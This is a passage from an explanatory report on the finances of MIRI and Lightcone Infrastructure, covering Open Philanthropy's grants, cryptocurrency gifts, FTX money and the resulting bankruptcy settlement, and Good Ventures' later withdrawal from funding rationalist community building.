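The five awards add up to $14,756,250, which confirms the commonly quoted total of about $14.8 million.

| Award date | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | General support |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | General support |
| June 2018 | $150,000 | Not stated | Retraining programme |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | General support |
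| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | General support |
| **Total** | **$14,756,250** | | |

MIRI's list of contributors shows $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, about $1.1 million more. Part of the difference may be money for AI Impacts, a project that studies strategic questions about AI and received its grants through MIRI. Open Philanthropy gave it $100,000 that way over two years and later added $50,000. Even if MIRI's list includes those grants, most of the difference is unexplained.

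The next table gives estimates of how much MIRI received each year, assuming that the 2017 grant arrived in three equal instalments starting in 2017. This is likely because MIRI's calculation of its Open Philanthropy money for 2020 and 2021 includes the second half of the 2019 grant but nothing from the 2017 grant.

| Year | Estimated payments | Share of MIRI's funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.50 million | 20–24% of expected revenue |
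| 2017 | $1.25 million | About half the budget (Open Philanthropy's aim) |
| 2018 | $1.40 million | About half the budget (the same aim) |
| 2019 | $2.84 million | Unknown |
| 2020 | $4.38 million | About 60% of the predicted budget |
| 2021 | $4.38 million | About 60% of the predicted budget |

The 2016 share is based on MIRI's forecast of $1.6 million to $2 million in other revenue. The later shares are based on budgets, which can differ a good deal from income. MIRI's tax returns would probably show sharper peaks, since US charities usually record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the funder promises it.

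If $1.25 million was half of MIRI's budget in 2017, the total was about $2.5 million. By 2020 it was about $7.3 million. Annual funding from other sources therefore rose from $1.25 million to roughly $2.9 million, but Open Philanthropy's share also rose, from half to about 60%. Some of the other funding also came from within EA, including $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2020.

### Conditions and influence

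Four of the five grants were for general support, so MIRI could spend them on any of its work. Open Philanthropy published no formal conditions, but in 2016 it wrote that it would probably stop renewing its support within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. It also said it expected to ask for much more of the staff's time, partly to discuss its concerns about MIRI.

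There is little sign that MIRI changed its research to suit Open Philanthropy. In May 2016, three months before the first grant, MIRI announced a new machine learning programme that was closer to what Open Philanthropy's advisers favoured. The review may already have been under way and could have influenced the programme, but neither organisation has described the programme as a concession.

Open Philanthropy wanted a case that was easier to evaluate, but by the time the retraining programme was running, MIRI was keeping much of its research private unless it had a reason to release it. Buck Shlegeris, who managed the programme, wrote in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* that most of his technical work was "nondisclosed-by-default". Open Philanthropy later made its largest grant to MIRI anyway. This is fairly good evidence that MIRI did not shape its work to please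 its biggest funder, though the committee may have seen private material that outsiders did not.

### After the last grant

Neither Open Philanthropy nor MIRI seems to have explained publicly why the general-support grants ended. The last one covered two years from early 2020. In February 2022, as that grant was ending, Open Philanthropy closed the committee and passed its work to two other teams. The new teams may have judged MIRI differently, or MIRI may have had enough money not to need a renewal.

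MIRI passed the exit test. After losing a funder that had covered about 60% of its budget, it held no public fundraiser until December 2025, when its reserves still exceeded a year's budget. Large cryptocurrency gifts made this much easier, and MIRI could hardly have counted on them when it accepted the 2020 grant. Without that grant or those gifts, MIRI's other income, roughly $2.9 million a year, would have covered about 40% of its planned budget. MIRI would have had to cut staff or abandon its plans to grow, but it could probably have survived, since it had run on about $2 million in 2016.

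## Cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI and Lightcone

MIRI's largest donor is an anonymous cryptocurrency investor who has given about $16.6 million. MIRI's finances page ranks the investor above Open Philanthropy, which is the largest of the donors who want recognition. MIRI received roughly $24 million in cryptocurrency across 2013, 2017, 2018 and 2021, far more than the total of Open Philanthropy's grants to it.

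### The first gifts and the boom of 2017

Jed McCaleb, who had founded the early Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox and created Ripple, a payment network with its own currency, XRP, made the first large cryptocurrency gift to MIRI in 2013. He gave XRP worth $525,000, about a third of MIRI's donations that year. CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* called it the largest single contribution in MIRI's history. MIRI sold the XRP gradually. According to its *2013 in Review* (2014), it had sold about a quarter for $227,000 by late March 2014. That was roughly 70% more than that quarter had been worth when McCaleb gave it.

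On 30 May 2017 an anonymous investor gave MIRI $1.01 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) describes the gift as a surprise.

Cryptocurrency prices peaked in December 2017, during MIRI's winter fundraiser. The campaign raised $2,504,625, twice its highest target, from 358 donors, and 66% of the money was in cryptocurrency. Vitalik Buterin gave $763,970 in ether near the end, according to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018). Christian Calderon gave $367,575 in Bitcoin, and Marius van Voorden gave $59,251. Three professional poker players, Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, matched $300,000 of other people's donations, also in cryptocurrency. These six people supplied about 60% of the total. Cryptocurrency made up 42% of the $5.85 million MIRI raised in 2017, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018).

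### The gifts of 2021

In May 2021 MIRI announced two much larger gifts. An anonymous donor gave 3,001 MKR, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. MKR are voting tokens in MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that runs a currency designed to keep a steady price. Buterin gave 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159.

MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) attributes the larger gift to a long-time supporter other than Buterin, but some secondary sources confuse the two gifts. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)*, for example, credits Buterin with about $15 million in 2021. His lifetime total of $5.4 million is far too small to include the larger gift. Without his 2021 gift, that total is about $1.03 million, which fits MIRI's statement that he had given over $1 million before then. He has therefore given MIRI little or nothing since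 that gift.

MIRI has published conflicting accounts of the anonymous donor's earlier giving. In 2021 it said the same person had given $1.01 million in 2017. On its finances page, MIRI now says the donor gave in 2018 and 2021, and that a different Ethereum investor gave in 2017. There were certainly two investors, because MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) lists $1.02 million from "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2", who was based in Canada. MIRI probably confused the two in one of its accounts of the 2021 donor. That donor's total is about $16.6 million either way.

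The donor limited MIRI to spending $2.5 million of the MKR money in each year from 2021 to 2024, with the remaining $5.6 million available in 2025. This published condition restricted how fast MIRI could spend the money but not what it could work on. Because MIRI had already sold the tokens, a later fall in their price could not reduce the gift.

### What the money bought

The 2017 windfall made MIRI grow faster than it had planned. MIRI spent about $2.1 million in 2017 and expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018, but spent over $3.75 million. Much of the extra money went into recruitment, including a series of workshops for computer scientists and about $170,000 for nine research interns. MIRI also spent around $300,000 on a larger office in Berkeley and gave raises to some staff who were paid well below market rates. Some of these costs would recur every year, so the one-time windfall increased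 the amount MIRI needed to raise in future.

The gifts of 2020 and 2021 let MIRI go six years without a fundraiser, as MIRI (2025) acknowledged when it next held one. Open Philanthropy's $7.7 million grant was part of the 2020 support, but the two cryptocurrency gifts of 2021 came to almost $20 million. A drop in annual spending from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022 also helped. MIRI (2024) explains that it scaled back its research ambitions while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022.

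The two gifts would have covered all of MIRI's spending for more than three and a half years at the 2022 rate. The anonymous donor's allowance alone could cover 46% of spending in 2022, and the final instalment could cover at least 80% of what MIRI expected to spend in 2025. MIRI could therefore rethink its strategy without first persuading Open Philanthropy or anyone else to fund the new one.

Lightcone received smaller cryptocurrency gifts than MIRI but needed them more urgently. Buterin and McCaleb each gave it $1 million in 2023, after the collapse of FTX removed one of its main funders. In Lightcone Infrastructure's appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka thanks them and several smaller donors for helping the organisation survive that year. Lightcone was cutting its annual budget from $8 million to $3 million, and the two gifts would have covered about eight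 months at the lower level. When Habryka wrote the appeal, Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank.

### Why the community had cryptocurrency donors

Lightcone Infrastructure says that many LessWrong readers got rich by acting on ideas they had learned from the site, including buying cryptocurrency early. It made this claim in a fundraising appeal and gave no figures, but there is other evidence that many MIRI supporters owned cryptocurrency.

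In November 2018 MIRI and 17 other charities took part in WeTrust Spring, a campaign that matched donations of ether. The matching formula, which Buterin had helped to devise, heavily weighted the number of donors. MIRI came first with 64 qualifying donations, and the Lupus Foundation was second with 22, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019). MIRI won over 91% of the matching money, though the whole campaign brought it only a little over $31,000. So besides its few very rich donors, MIRI had unusually many supporters who held a little ether and were willing to donate some.

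Early buying doesn't account for Buterin or McCaleb, who helped create cryptocurrencies. Habryka thinks unconventional ideas attracted them. He made this argument to Moskovitz in the comments on Open Philanthropy's announcement that Good Ventures was leaving several areas of work. Habryka wrote that a very substantial part of the money from Buterin, McCaleb and Tallinn was "downstream of these 'weirder' things". His examples included LessWrong, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, along with research on decision theory, mind uploading and wild animal suffering. Open Philanthropy had supported some of this work, and he expected the withdrawal to reduce the total support available to effective altruism and related efforts.

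Moskovitz asked whether Habryka meant that Open Philanthropy's past actions had brought in these donors. He found it counterintuitive that the three would have stayed away otherwise, and thought a different approach might have created a much larger coalition. He had also seen the movement becoming less appealing to other funders. But he admitted he had no good way to resolve the disagreement.

The dates support Moskovitz's doubt about Open Philanthropy's role. Tallinn was funding MIRI by 2010 and McCaleb by 2013, and Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016. Open Philanthropy could have influenced Buterin, whose first large gift with a known date came in December 2017. But the dates also fit Habryka's broader point, because Tallinn and McCaleb chose MIRI when its research was well outside the mainstream and it had few institutional funders. It is much harder to judge whether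 more conventional work would have attracted more money, because there is no record of the donors who decided not to give.

### The donors' ties to effective altruism

In May 2021, Buterin gave GiveWell $54 million in ether, about twelve times what he gave MIRI in the same round of gifts, according to the EA Forum thread *Vitalik Buterin just donated USD54M in ETH to GiveWell*. He gave even more to causes less closely tied to effective altruism, including tokens nominally worth $330 million to the Methuselah Foundation, an anti-ageing charity, and $1 billion to a Covid relief fund in India.

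In *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*, the effective altruist Greg Colbourn said the movement's members "might well have had some influence" on these gifts, but he was not sure they could claim credit. Another user shared his doubt and pointed to Buterin's comments on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation. Buterin is clearly willing to fund EA charities, but that doesn't show he supported MIRI because of the movement.

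The poker players have a more direct link to the movement, because they worked with Raising for Effective Giving, which raises money from poker players for charities that effective altruists favour. Their offer also covered nine other organisations, including GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. MIRI has received $132,226 from Alameda Research, the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX and was a prominent effective altruist.

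McCaleb's views on effective altruism are harder to establish. His gifts to MIRI and Lightcone show at least ten years of interest in rationalist institutions, but he could have that interest with or without any attachment to EA. MIRI credits him with $773,137 in total. The amount above his original $525,000 could come from later donations or from MIRI selling his XRP at higher prices.

The Canadian investor gave through a fund that Rethink Charity Forward had set up. Rethink Charity Forward's parent, Rethink Charity, helped organise EA donors' giving on other occasions. But the fund was meant to give MIRI's Canadian supporters a tax deduction, so an investor with no interest in EA would have had good reason to use it.

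MIRI found in 2013 that it struggled to win new donors who had not already spent time with effective altruism, rationality or the risks of advanced AI. It reported that 21 of the about 35 larger donors who answered its survey had first encountered it through Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong. It is therefore plausible that many of its cryptocurrency donors also came through the rationalist community. This is not enough evidence to classify the anonymous investor, however, and leaving $16.6 million unclassified makes effective altruism's share of MIRI's funding harder to estimate.

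### Donations and the price of cryptocurrency

Relying on these donors means that income can fall sharply when cryptocurrency prices do. The table separates cryptocurrency from other money in three winter fundraisers. The amounts for 2017 and 2018 are calculated from the percentages MIRI published.

| Fundraiser | Total | Cryptocurrency | Other donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.50 million | $1.65 million | $0.85 million |
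| 2018 | $0.95 million | $0.06 million | $0.89 million |
| 2019 | $0.60 million | Unknown | At most $0.60 million |

Other donations rose slightly between 2017 and 2018, so the drop in cryptocurrency gifts explains the whole fall in the total. The Canadian investor's $1.02 million helped limit the fall in MIRI's full-year income to 12%, leaving it at about $5.1 million.

Cryptocurrency prices explain much less of the next fall, in 2019. The total fell by about $350,000, but cryptocurrency holders had given only about $57,000 in the 2018 fundraiser. Some donors did tell MIRI that they were waiting for a better ether price before giving again. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* suggests several other reasons, including MIRI's policy of keeping research private and a shortage of matching offers. It adds that one to four large donors strongly affect the result each year, and that many of them give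 only once or sporadically. In 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000.

The price of donated cryptocurrency can also change before the recipient sells it. Most of Buterin's donations to the Methuselah Foundation and the Indian relief fund were in newer cryptocurrencies, which lost much of their value as soon as news of the transactions spread. MIRI and GiveWell received ether instead.

MIRI missed the $6 million goal of its December 2025 fundraiser. It thought a cryptocurrency downturn during much of the last quarter might have reduced giving from a group that had supported it heavily in boom years. In January 2026, an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million. MIRI's finances page now lists a new anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2026, ranked between Buterin and Tallinn. A $2.9 million gift would fit that position, so this is probably the same donor. If so, MIRI received one of its largest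 cryptocurrency gifts just after a bad quarter for the market.

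## LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the money behind them

Lightcone never received a cryptocurrency gift on the scale of MIRI's in 2021. Most of its growth depended on Open Philanthropy, SFF and the FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the FTX exchange's foundation. Nick Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, ran the Future Fund until FTX collapsed. So two of Lightcone's three big funders, Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, were at the centre of effective altruism, and Lightcone had lost both by the end of 2024.

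### LessWrong's decline and relaunch

The LessWrong of 2009 ran on an adapted copy of Reddit's open-source code, which the software company Trike Apps maintained. The site stayed online when its best-known writers drifted away. In a comment under Lightcone Infrastructure's appeal of late 2024, Habryka recalls that it still had moderators, working servers and people fixing bugs, but no new development. For example, the site did not keep up as readers moved to mobile phones, which he considers a large part of its decline.

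He was replying to a reader who doubted that LessWrong needed so many new features, so his explanation was also an argument for funding his developers. The site had also lost Yudkowsky and other popular writers, which could explain the decline at least as well.

By 2024 most measures of activity on the relaunched site were four or five times their 2017 level and about twice the old site's peak. Users had added around 30,000 posts and 100,000 comments. Traffic peaked in 2023, after ChatGPT's release and an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*, and then fell. Habryka thinks the FTX scandal contributed to the fall but hurt LessWrong much less than the EA Forum or 80,000 Hours. If he is right, many of LessWrong's readers came for reasons that had little to do with EA.

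### The Alignment Forum

In 2015 MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a small site for the kind of mathematical research that Open Philanthropy reviewed the following year. Habryka's team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 to replace it and to cover a wider range of approaches.

According to Lightcone's 2024 appeal, the Alignment Forum was meant to make the field less dependent on private conversations with a few researchers, mostly around MIRI and Paul Christiano. Lightcone thought a newcomer relying on public material would have needed more than 200 hours to understand the field in 2017, if it was possible at all, but only 20 to 30 hours of good reading by 2020. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, was more restrained in 2020, writing that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

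MIRI's researchers kept publishing on the new forum, but it also carried work from outside MIRI. In 2018 Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI published *Embedded Agency*, an illustrated introduction to their research. Christiano, who worked on quite different methods, published his influential essay *What Failure Looks Like* only on the Alignment Forum, although he had his own alignment blog.

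### Who owned, moderated and paid for the sites

For several years, three rationalist organisations shared the running of LessWrong. MIRI owned the web address, CFAR was the legal recipient of grants for Habryka's team, and that team wrote the software and decided what people could post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. No EA organisation had any of these roles.

People outside the team tried to influence moderation. *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, an EA Forum page, reproduces an October 2022 message in which Habryka said that several "pretty influential people" had recently asked him to delete posts or comments, or to threaten the people who wrote them with moderation. The topics included whether OpenAI took alignment seriously and the use of gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population, against malaria. Habryka thought that most of these requests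 were about reputation, and noted that nobody had first argued against the posts in public. He also worried that he had narrowed what people felt able to discuss on LessWrong by making it look more respectable. He didn't say whether any of the people who contacted him were funders.

The EA Forum adopted LessWrong's code in 2019, according to Lightcone Infrastructure. Donations to LessWrong's developers therefore also helped EA, though the shared code gives Lightcone no say over what the EA Forum publishes.

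The forums can't realistically cover their own costs. Each year LessWrong costs more than $1 million and gets about 20 million page views. At a typical rate of $2 per thousand views, advertising would bring in $40,000, or at most 4% of the cost. Donors have to provide nearly all the rest.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy's first grant to the team was $300,000 in April 2020. Good Ventures' *LessWrong — General Support* says the money was for LessWrong and for the team's work on other "rationalist and effective altruism community websites and projects". Good Ventures lists another $460,000 in May 2021.

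In September 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger grant of $4.5 million over two years for general support, which could also pay for the team's offices. Another two-year grant, which Good Ventures dates to October 2023, was for $2.96 million. According to Open Philanthropy, $2.59 million of it was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work, so Open Philanthropy was already ending its support for everything except LessWrong and new projects. Good Ventures later decided to stop funding LessWrong too.

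Open Philanthropy awarded the team $8.22 million in total for community building, a little over half of what it awarded MIRI. Good Ventures lists the 2022 grants under "growing and empowering the EA community", while Open Philanthropy's page for the same grants refers to people "focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". Both organisations use the second description for the 2023 award, so Open Philanthropy probably renamed the programme. Under the earlier name, at least, Open Philanthropy, LessWrong's largest EA funder, counted LessWrong as part of the EA community, much as it had counted MIRI in 2016.

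The table lists the larger payments with known amounts. The source for the 2021 SFF grant is Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026), a database entry that the site's automated check could not fully confirm.

| Date | Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $300,000 | LessWrong and related sites |
| May 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $460,000 | LessWrong and related sites |
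| July 2021 | SFF | $380,000 (weak source) | General support |
| March to October 2022 | FTX | About $4 million | Mainly offices and the two forums |
| September 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $4.5 million | General support over two years |
| 2023 | Buterin and McCaleb | $2 million | Keeping Lightcone open |
| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $2.96 million | LessWrong and new projects, plus the exit grant |
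| By late 2024 | Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation | $1.7 million | Settlement with FTX |

### The surveys of 2020 and 2023

Open Philanthropy had unusually good evidence about what LessWrong had achieved. It twice surveyed people it thought were doing the most promising work on global catastrophic risks, including AI, and asked what had drawn them into the field or made them more effective. About 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023.

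In 2020 Open Philanthropy weighted the answers by how valuable it expected each person's work to be, and compared the results with what each organisation had spent. LessWrong had cost $46 per point of impact, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours, $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism together with the EA Forum, and $273 for CFAR. Only SPARC, a mostly volunteer-run programme, did better than LessWrong, at $9, but that figure ignores the value of the volunteers' time. The list was incomplete, partly because Open Philanthropy favoured organisations whose budgets were easy to find.

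For 2023, Open Philanthropy told Lightcone only how many times respondents had named each influence among their top four. Habryka combined these counts with his own estimates of annual budgets from 2020 to early 2023.

| Influence | Mentions | Annual budget | Mentions per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | About $6 million | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | About $5 million | About 5 |
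| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 70 | About $6 million | 3.6 |
| LessWrong and Lightcone's other work | 55 | About $2.3 million | 6.8 |

The count for LessWrong leaves out Yudkowsky's writing, which got another 45 mentions. Habryka called the calculation "an abuse of numbers", and Lightcone's first place doesn't mean much, because Open Philanthropy had rounded all the counts to the nearest five and Lightcone would have tied with 80,000 Hours if it had received about three fewer mentions. The table still suggests that LessWrong was roughly as cost-effective as EA's main recruiting programmes, on a much smaller budget.

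Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy considered the surveys good evidence that the forums had affected many careers in AI safety. He broadly accepted the method, though he stressed how rough it was. His main reservation was that the surveys could hardly detect harm. Open Philanthropy asked about bad influences, but it had invited people because they were doing work it liked, so the group was unlikely to include anyone LessWrong had put off the field. The surveys also could not show whether the same discussions would have happened on another site, perhaps a better one.

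The surveys measure what past spending achieved on average, which may be more than a new donation would achieve. Users write most of LessWrong for free, so the first few hundred thousand dollars, which keep the site running, may do far more good than the next few hundred thousand. Rose guessed that the benefit of extra money fell perhaps three to ten times as steeply for LessWrong as for many other grantees, but called this "a very made-up number". He added that he felt no debt to LessWrong, which makes his generally favourable opinion a little more convincing.

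### What FTX paid for

FTX made all its payments to Lightcone between March and October 2022. They totaled about $4 million, according to Habryka's answers to questions about the case on the EA Forum. Most of the money went to LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace in Berkeley for people working on existential risk, rationality or effective altruism. The offices, which the team had opened in August 2021, cost around $110,000 a month for rent, food and contractors. Perhaps 500 to 600 people used them in all.

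FTX encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively and put up a $1 million deposit towards buying the hotel that became Lighthaven, Lightcone's campus, but it gave no grant for the project. An escrow company, which holds money for both sides until a sale is complete, was supposed to return the deposit to FTX afterwards. The sale went through on 4 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy a week later. The escrow company then couldn't reach anyone at FTX who could take the money back.

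By then Lightcone had spent or committed nearly all of the grants. It ran out of cash after paying for its renovations in early 2023 and stayed in debt until around the third quarter of that year.

Lightcone closed the offices in March 2023. Habryka said the reason was a loss of trust in the people they served. The offices made sense to him only if the EA, rationalist and AI alignment communities were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had begun to doubt this before the FTX collapse, which made his doubts much stronger. A colleague told the offices' users that the team wanted to "renegotiate our relationship to the entire EA/longtermist ecosystem". Seven months later Lightcone accepted its last grant from Open Philanthropy. It was distancing itself from EA while it still needed EA money, which suggests that the funding did not make it much more loyal.

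### The lawsuit and the settlement

US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate repay creditors by recovering some of the money the company gave away before it collapsed. This can apply even if the recipient was an honest charity that has already spent the money. Lightcone was an obvious target because it had received all of its FTX money in the eight months or so before the bankruptcy.

The estate began sending letters in 2023. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024) cites court filings in which the estate complained that CFAR had ignored it for months and responded only after a legal motion in October 2023. Habryka admits he didn't answer some of the letters. He spent several months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer and recalls that every one he interviewed told him to wait. He now thinks that was "kind of a mistake".

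Meanwhile he asked both of Lightcone's remaining big funders for money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused to give any for that purpose. SFF did not designate its grant for repaying them, and the grant was barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts. Lightcone then offered the estate roughly $700,000 out of about $900,000 in assets and cash. The offer was about 17.5% of FTX's grants, and the estate rejected it without a counter-offer.

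On 13 May 2024 FTX and four related companies sued CFAR, Lightcone, the company that owned the campus, and FTX's own charitable foundation. The Delaware Bankruptcy Court's docket for *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) classifies the case as an attempt to recover fraudulent transfers, where the fraud at issue was FTX's rather than the charity's.

The estate wanted $4.9 million back. Protos lists the $1 million deposit separately, but Habryka says the estate had included it in that total. His figures are consistent with this, since $4 million in grants plus the deposit comes to about $5 million. The estate also claimed that FTX money had helped to buy the hotel. Habryka denied this and said Lightcone had never owned the deposit. Each side had a legal interest in its version, but they agree that FTX provided the deposit.

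Some EA Forum users thought Lightcone should have returned the money voluntarily. One pointed out that a charity that spends a donation gets something for its cause, while the victims of the fraud get nothing. Habryka replied that he probably would have returned the money if Lightcone had still had it.

Effective Ventures, the charity group that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, made a very different settlement. Habryka reported that its US branch had asked the court to approve repayment of the full $22.5 million it received from FTX in 2022. He guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying. If he was right, EA's largest funder helped a central EA organisation repay FTX but declined to do the same for Lightcone.

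Lightcone settled by the end of November 2024 for $1.7 million. Habryka described this as returning around half of FTX's funding, though it was about 43% of the $4 million in grants. Lightcone spent roughly another $600,000, or 15%, on legal costs. In total it lost more than half the value of the grants, after it had already spent nearly all of the money.

The case also delayed Lightcone's legal independence. Habryka had incorporated Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. as a separate nonprofit, but by the time of the suit it had done nothing more substantial than receive $50 into a bank account. The team was still a project of CFAR, so CFAR was also a defendant in a dispute over money that Habryka's team had spent.

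### Tallinn's advance

Lightcone could not have paid the settlement from its own reserves. Tallinn and SFC, the parent organisation of SFF, provided the $1.7 million, mostly as an advance on future donations. Tallinn would pay only half of each later gift that SFF's process recommended to Lightcone, until the amount he withheld reached $1.29 million. The remaining $410,000 was in effect a gift. The $1.29 million figure came out of the settlement negotiations, and Tallinn thought it was fairer than the full amount.

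If SFF's evaluators recommend $1 million for Lightcone, Tallinn pays $500,000 and counts the other $500,000 towards the advance. At that rate, Lightcone needs about $2.58 million in recommendations to clear the whole advance, and receives half of that in cash.

The arrangement also applied to matching grants. For its December 2025 fundraiser, Lightcone had secured a 25% match from SFF on up to $2.6 million in donations. Half of the match went towards the advance, so a $100 donation brought Lightcone another $12.50 instead of $25. If Lightcone had raised the full $2.6 million, it would have received $325,000 of the $650,000 match.

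In that appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure told donors that reaching the target would bring it very close to receiving its SFF recommendations in full again. This implies that Tallinn had already withheld somewhat less than $1 million. Lightcone's Every.org donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, shows $1,457,155 raised. If SFF matched all of it, Lightcone would have received about $182,000 from the match and paid off the same amount. Donations made outside Every.org would add to both figures.

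These terms were generous, since Lightcone owed nothing unless SFF kept recommending gifts to it. But they made Lightcone more reliant on Tallinn, whose company already held its mortgage.

### One sixth of the 2022 funding

In the 2024 appeal, Habryka gave what he called an extremely rough estimate of Lightcone's funding losses. He treated FTX, Open Philanthropy and SFF as each having supplied a third of its funding in 2022. Losing FTX and Open Philanthropy removed two thirds, and Tallinn's advance would take half of SFF's third, leaving one sixth.

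The thirds were probably not equal. FTX gave about $4 million in 2022, while Open Philanthropy's grant that year averaged $2.25 million a year over two years. The estimate also excludes new funders. Lightcone raised just over $2 million in that fundraiser. In mid-2025 it also received a grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund, a smaller EA funder that Lightcone had previously avoided because Habryka helped to manage a sister fund. He did not expect another grant, because the fund was about to join the Centre for Effective Altruism and he thought its new leaders would worry more about being associated with Lightcone.

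## Good Ventures' withdrawal from rationalist community building

Lightcone's last grant from Open Philanthropy was meant to last two years from October 2023. Eight months in, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas, and rationalist community building turned out to be one of them. Moskovitz and Habryka then argued about the decision in public, and their exchange is probably the best record of why EA's largest donors stopped paying for LessWrong.

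### The announcement

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, announced the decision on the EA Forum on 14 June 2024, in *An update from Good Ventures*. In the statement he linked to, Good Ventures wrote that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, and would stop expanding into new causes for the time being. It said it had added programmes quickly and underestimated how much time and energy each would take from its leaders, who now wanted to concentrate on work they felt "more bought in" to. Good Ventures told grantees that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and did not reflect the value of their work. It acknowledged that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities.

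Good Ventures told the affected grantees but published no list of the sub-causes. Berger gave one example of work it would not fund: research into whether digital minds could matter morally, which his staff had hoped to explore. EA Forum users named several others, including wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing. Moskovitz said in the comments that he was deliberately withholding details because he expected effective altruists to use any further information to attack the decision.

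The sums were small for Good Ventures. Habryka later estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, in a thread in *lukeprog's quick takes*, the EA Forum posts of Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI before joining Open Philanthropy. By that estimate, the whole cut came to less than $30 million. Lightcone's last grant had averaged about $1.5 million a year, or 0.25% of the total. The loss mattered far more to Lightcone, which had few other large funders.

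### How the decision reached Lightcone

Readers learned mainly from Habryka that the cuts extended to rationalists. In a comment on Berger's post, he wrote that Lightcone obviously worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still funded, but apparently not in a way that allowed Open Philanthropy to support it. He was relying on an email he had received and on what he had heard informally. Moskovitz did not contradict him, and in his replies treated the rationalist community as something he no longer wanted to fund.

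In its appeal at the end of 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure wrote that Open Philanthropy could not make grants through Good Ventures to projects involved in "rationality community building", even if most of the benefit came through AI researchers who were not rationalists. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes a stricter version of this passage, which rules out projects that do almost any amount of such work. Under that version, an AI safety group might lose all its funding for running one rationality workshop a year. Habryka found the exact limits confusing and thought the funders were still working them out, but he considered Lightcone "solidly out".

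Habryka's account of Lightcone's position is well supported, since it agrees with what Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy wrote. His claims about other organisations are much less well supported. He wrote on LessWrong that MIRI, CFAR, the Future of Humanity Institute and many of the field's early thinkers could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money, but some of this was guesswork, and he soon added exceptions. For instance, he had included the Alignment Research Center, then explained that the centre itself had mostly been avoiding the money because of a conflict of interest. Muehlhauser later wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded the centre before and would do so again, depending partly on whether the centre needed the money.

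### Responsibility for grantees

Moskovitz later deleted his EA Forum account, so his comments there are now anonymous, but the replies make clear which are his. He mainly argued that he couldn't separate himself from what his grantees did. He could not know them all, and he thought he remained responsible for them, "reputationally or otherwise".

Moskovitz gave the example of a grant Good Ventures made in 2019 to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin. But people in the city still blamed him for supporting Boudin, and a public clarification did little to change their minds.

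One commenter suggested that Good Ventures could give an independent grantmaker a large endowment and let it take responsibility for unusual projects. Moskovitz had once proposed the same thing, but his team had persuaded him that critics would blame him no matter who made the decisions. Habryka agreed that they would. He had still argued for an endowment many times, because it would have created a truly separate funder, but he thought it was now too late.

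Habryka believed Moskovitz was exaggerating the need to defend each grant. He pointed out that the public mostly lets billionaires buy yachts without explaining themselves. He also thought Moskovitz was responsible for what he chose not to fund. Good Ventures was spending millions on the growth of EA and AI safety, but in Habryka's view neglecting the places where those communities could argue and learn. He compared this to a manager who hires too many people and takes no interest in training them or in the company's culture.

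The comparison with yachts is not very convincing, because a yacht's owner doesn't have to answer for anyone's opinions or choice of speakers. The Boudin case is closer to funding a forum or a conference venue, and there the public did hold Moskovitz responsible. Habryka's point about neglected institutions is stronger, but it is a reason for someone to fund LessWrong, and Moskovitz could accept it and still want someone else to do so.

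### Attention and political influence

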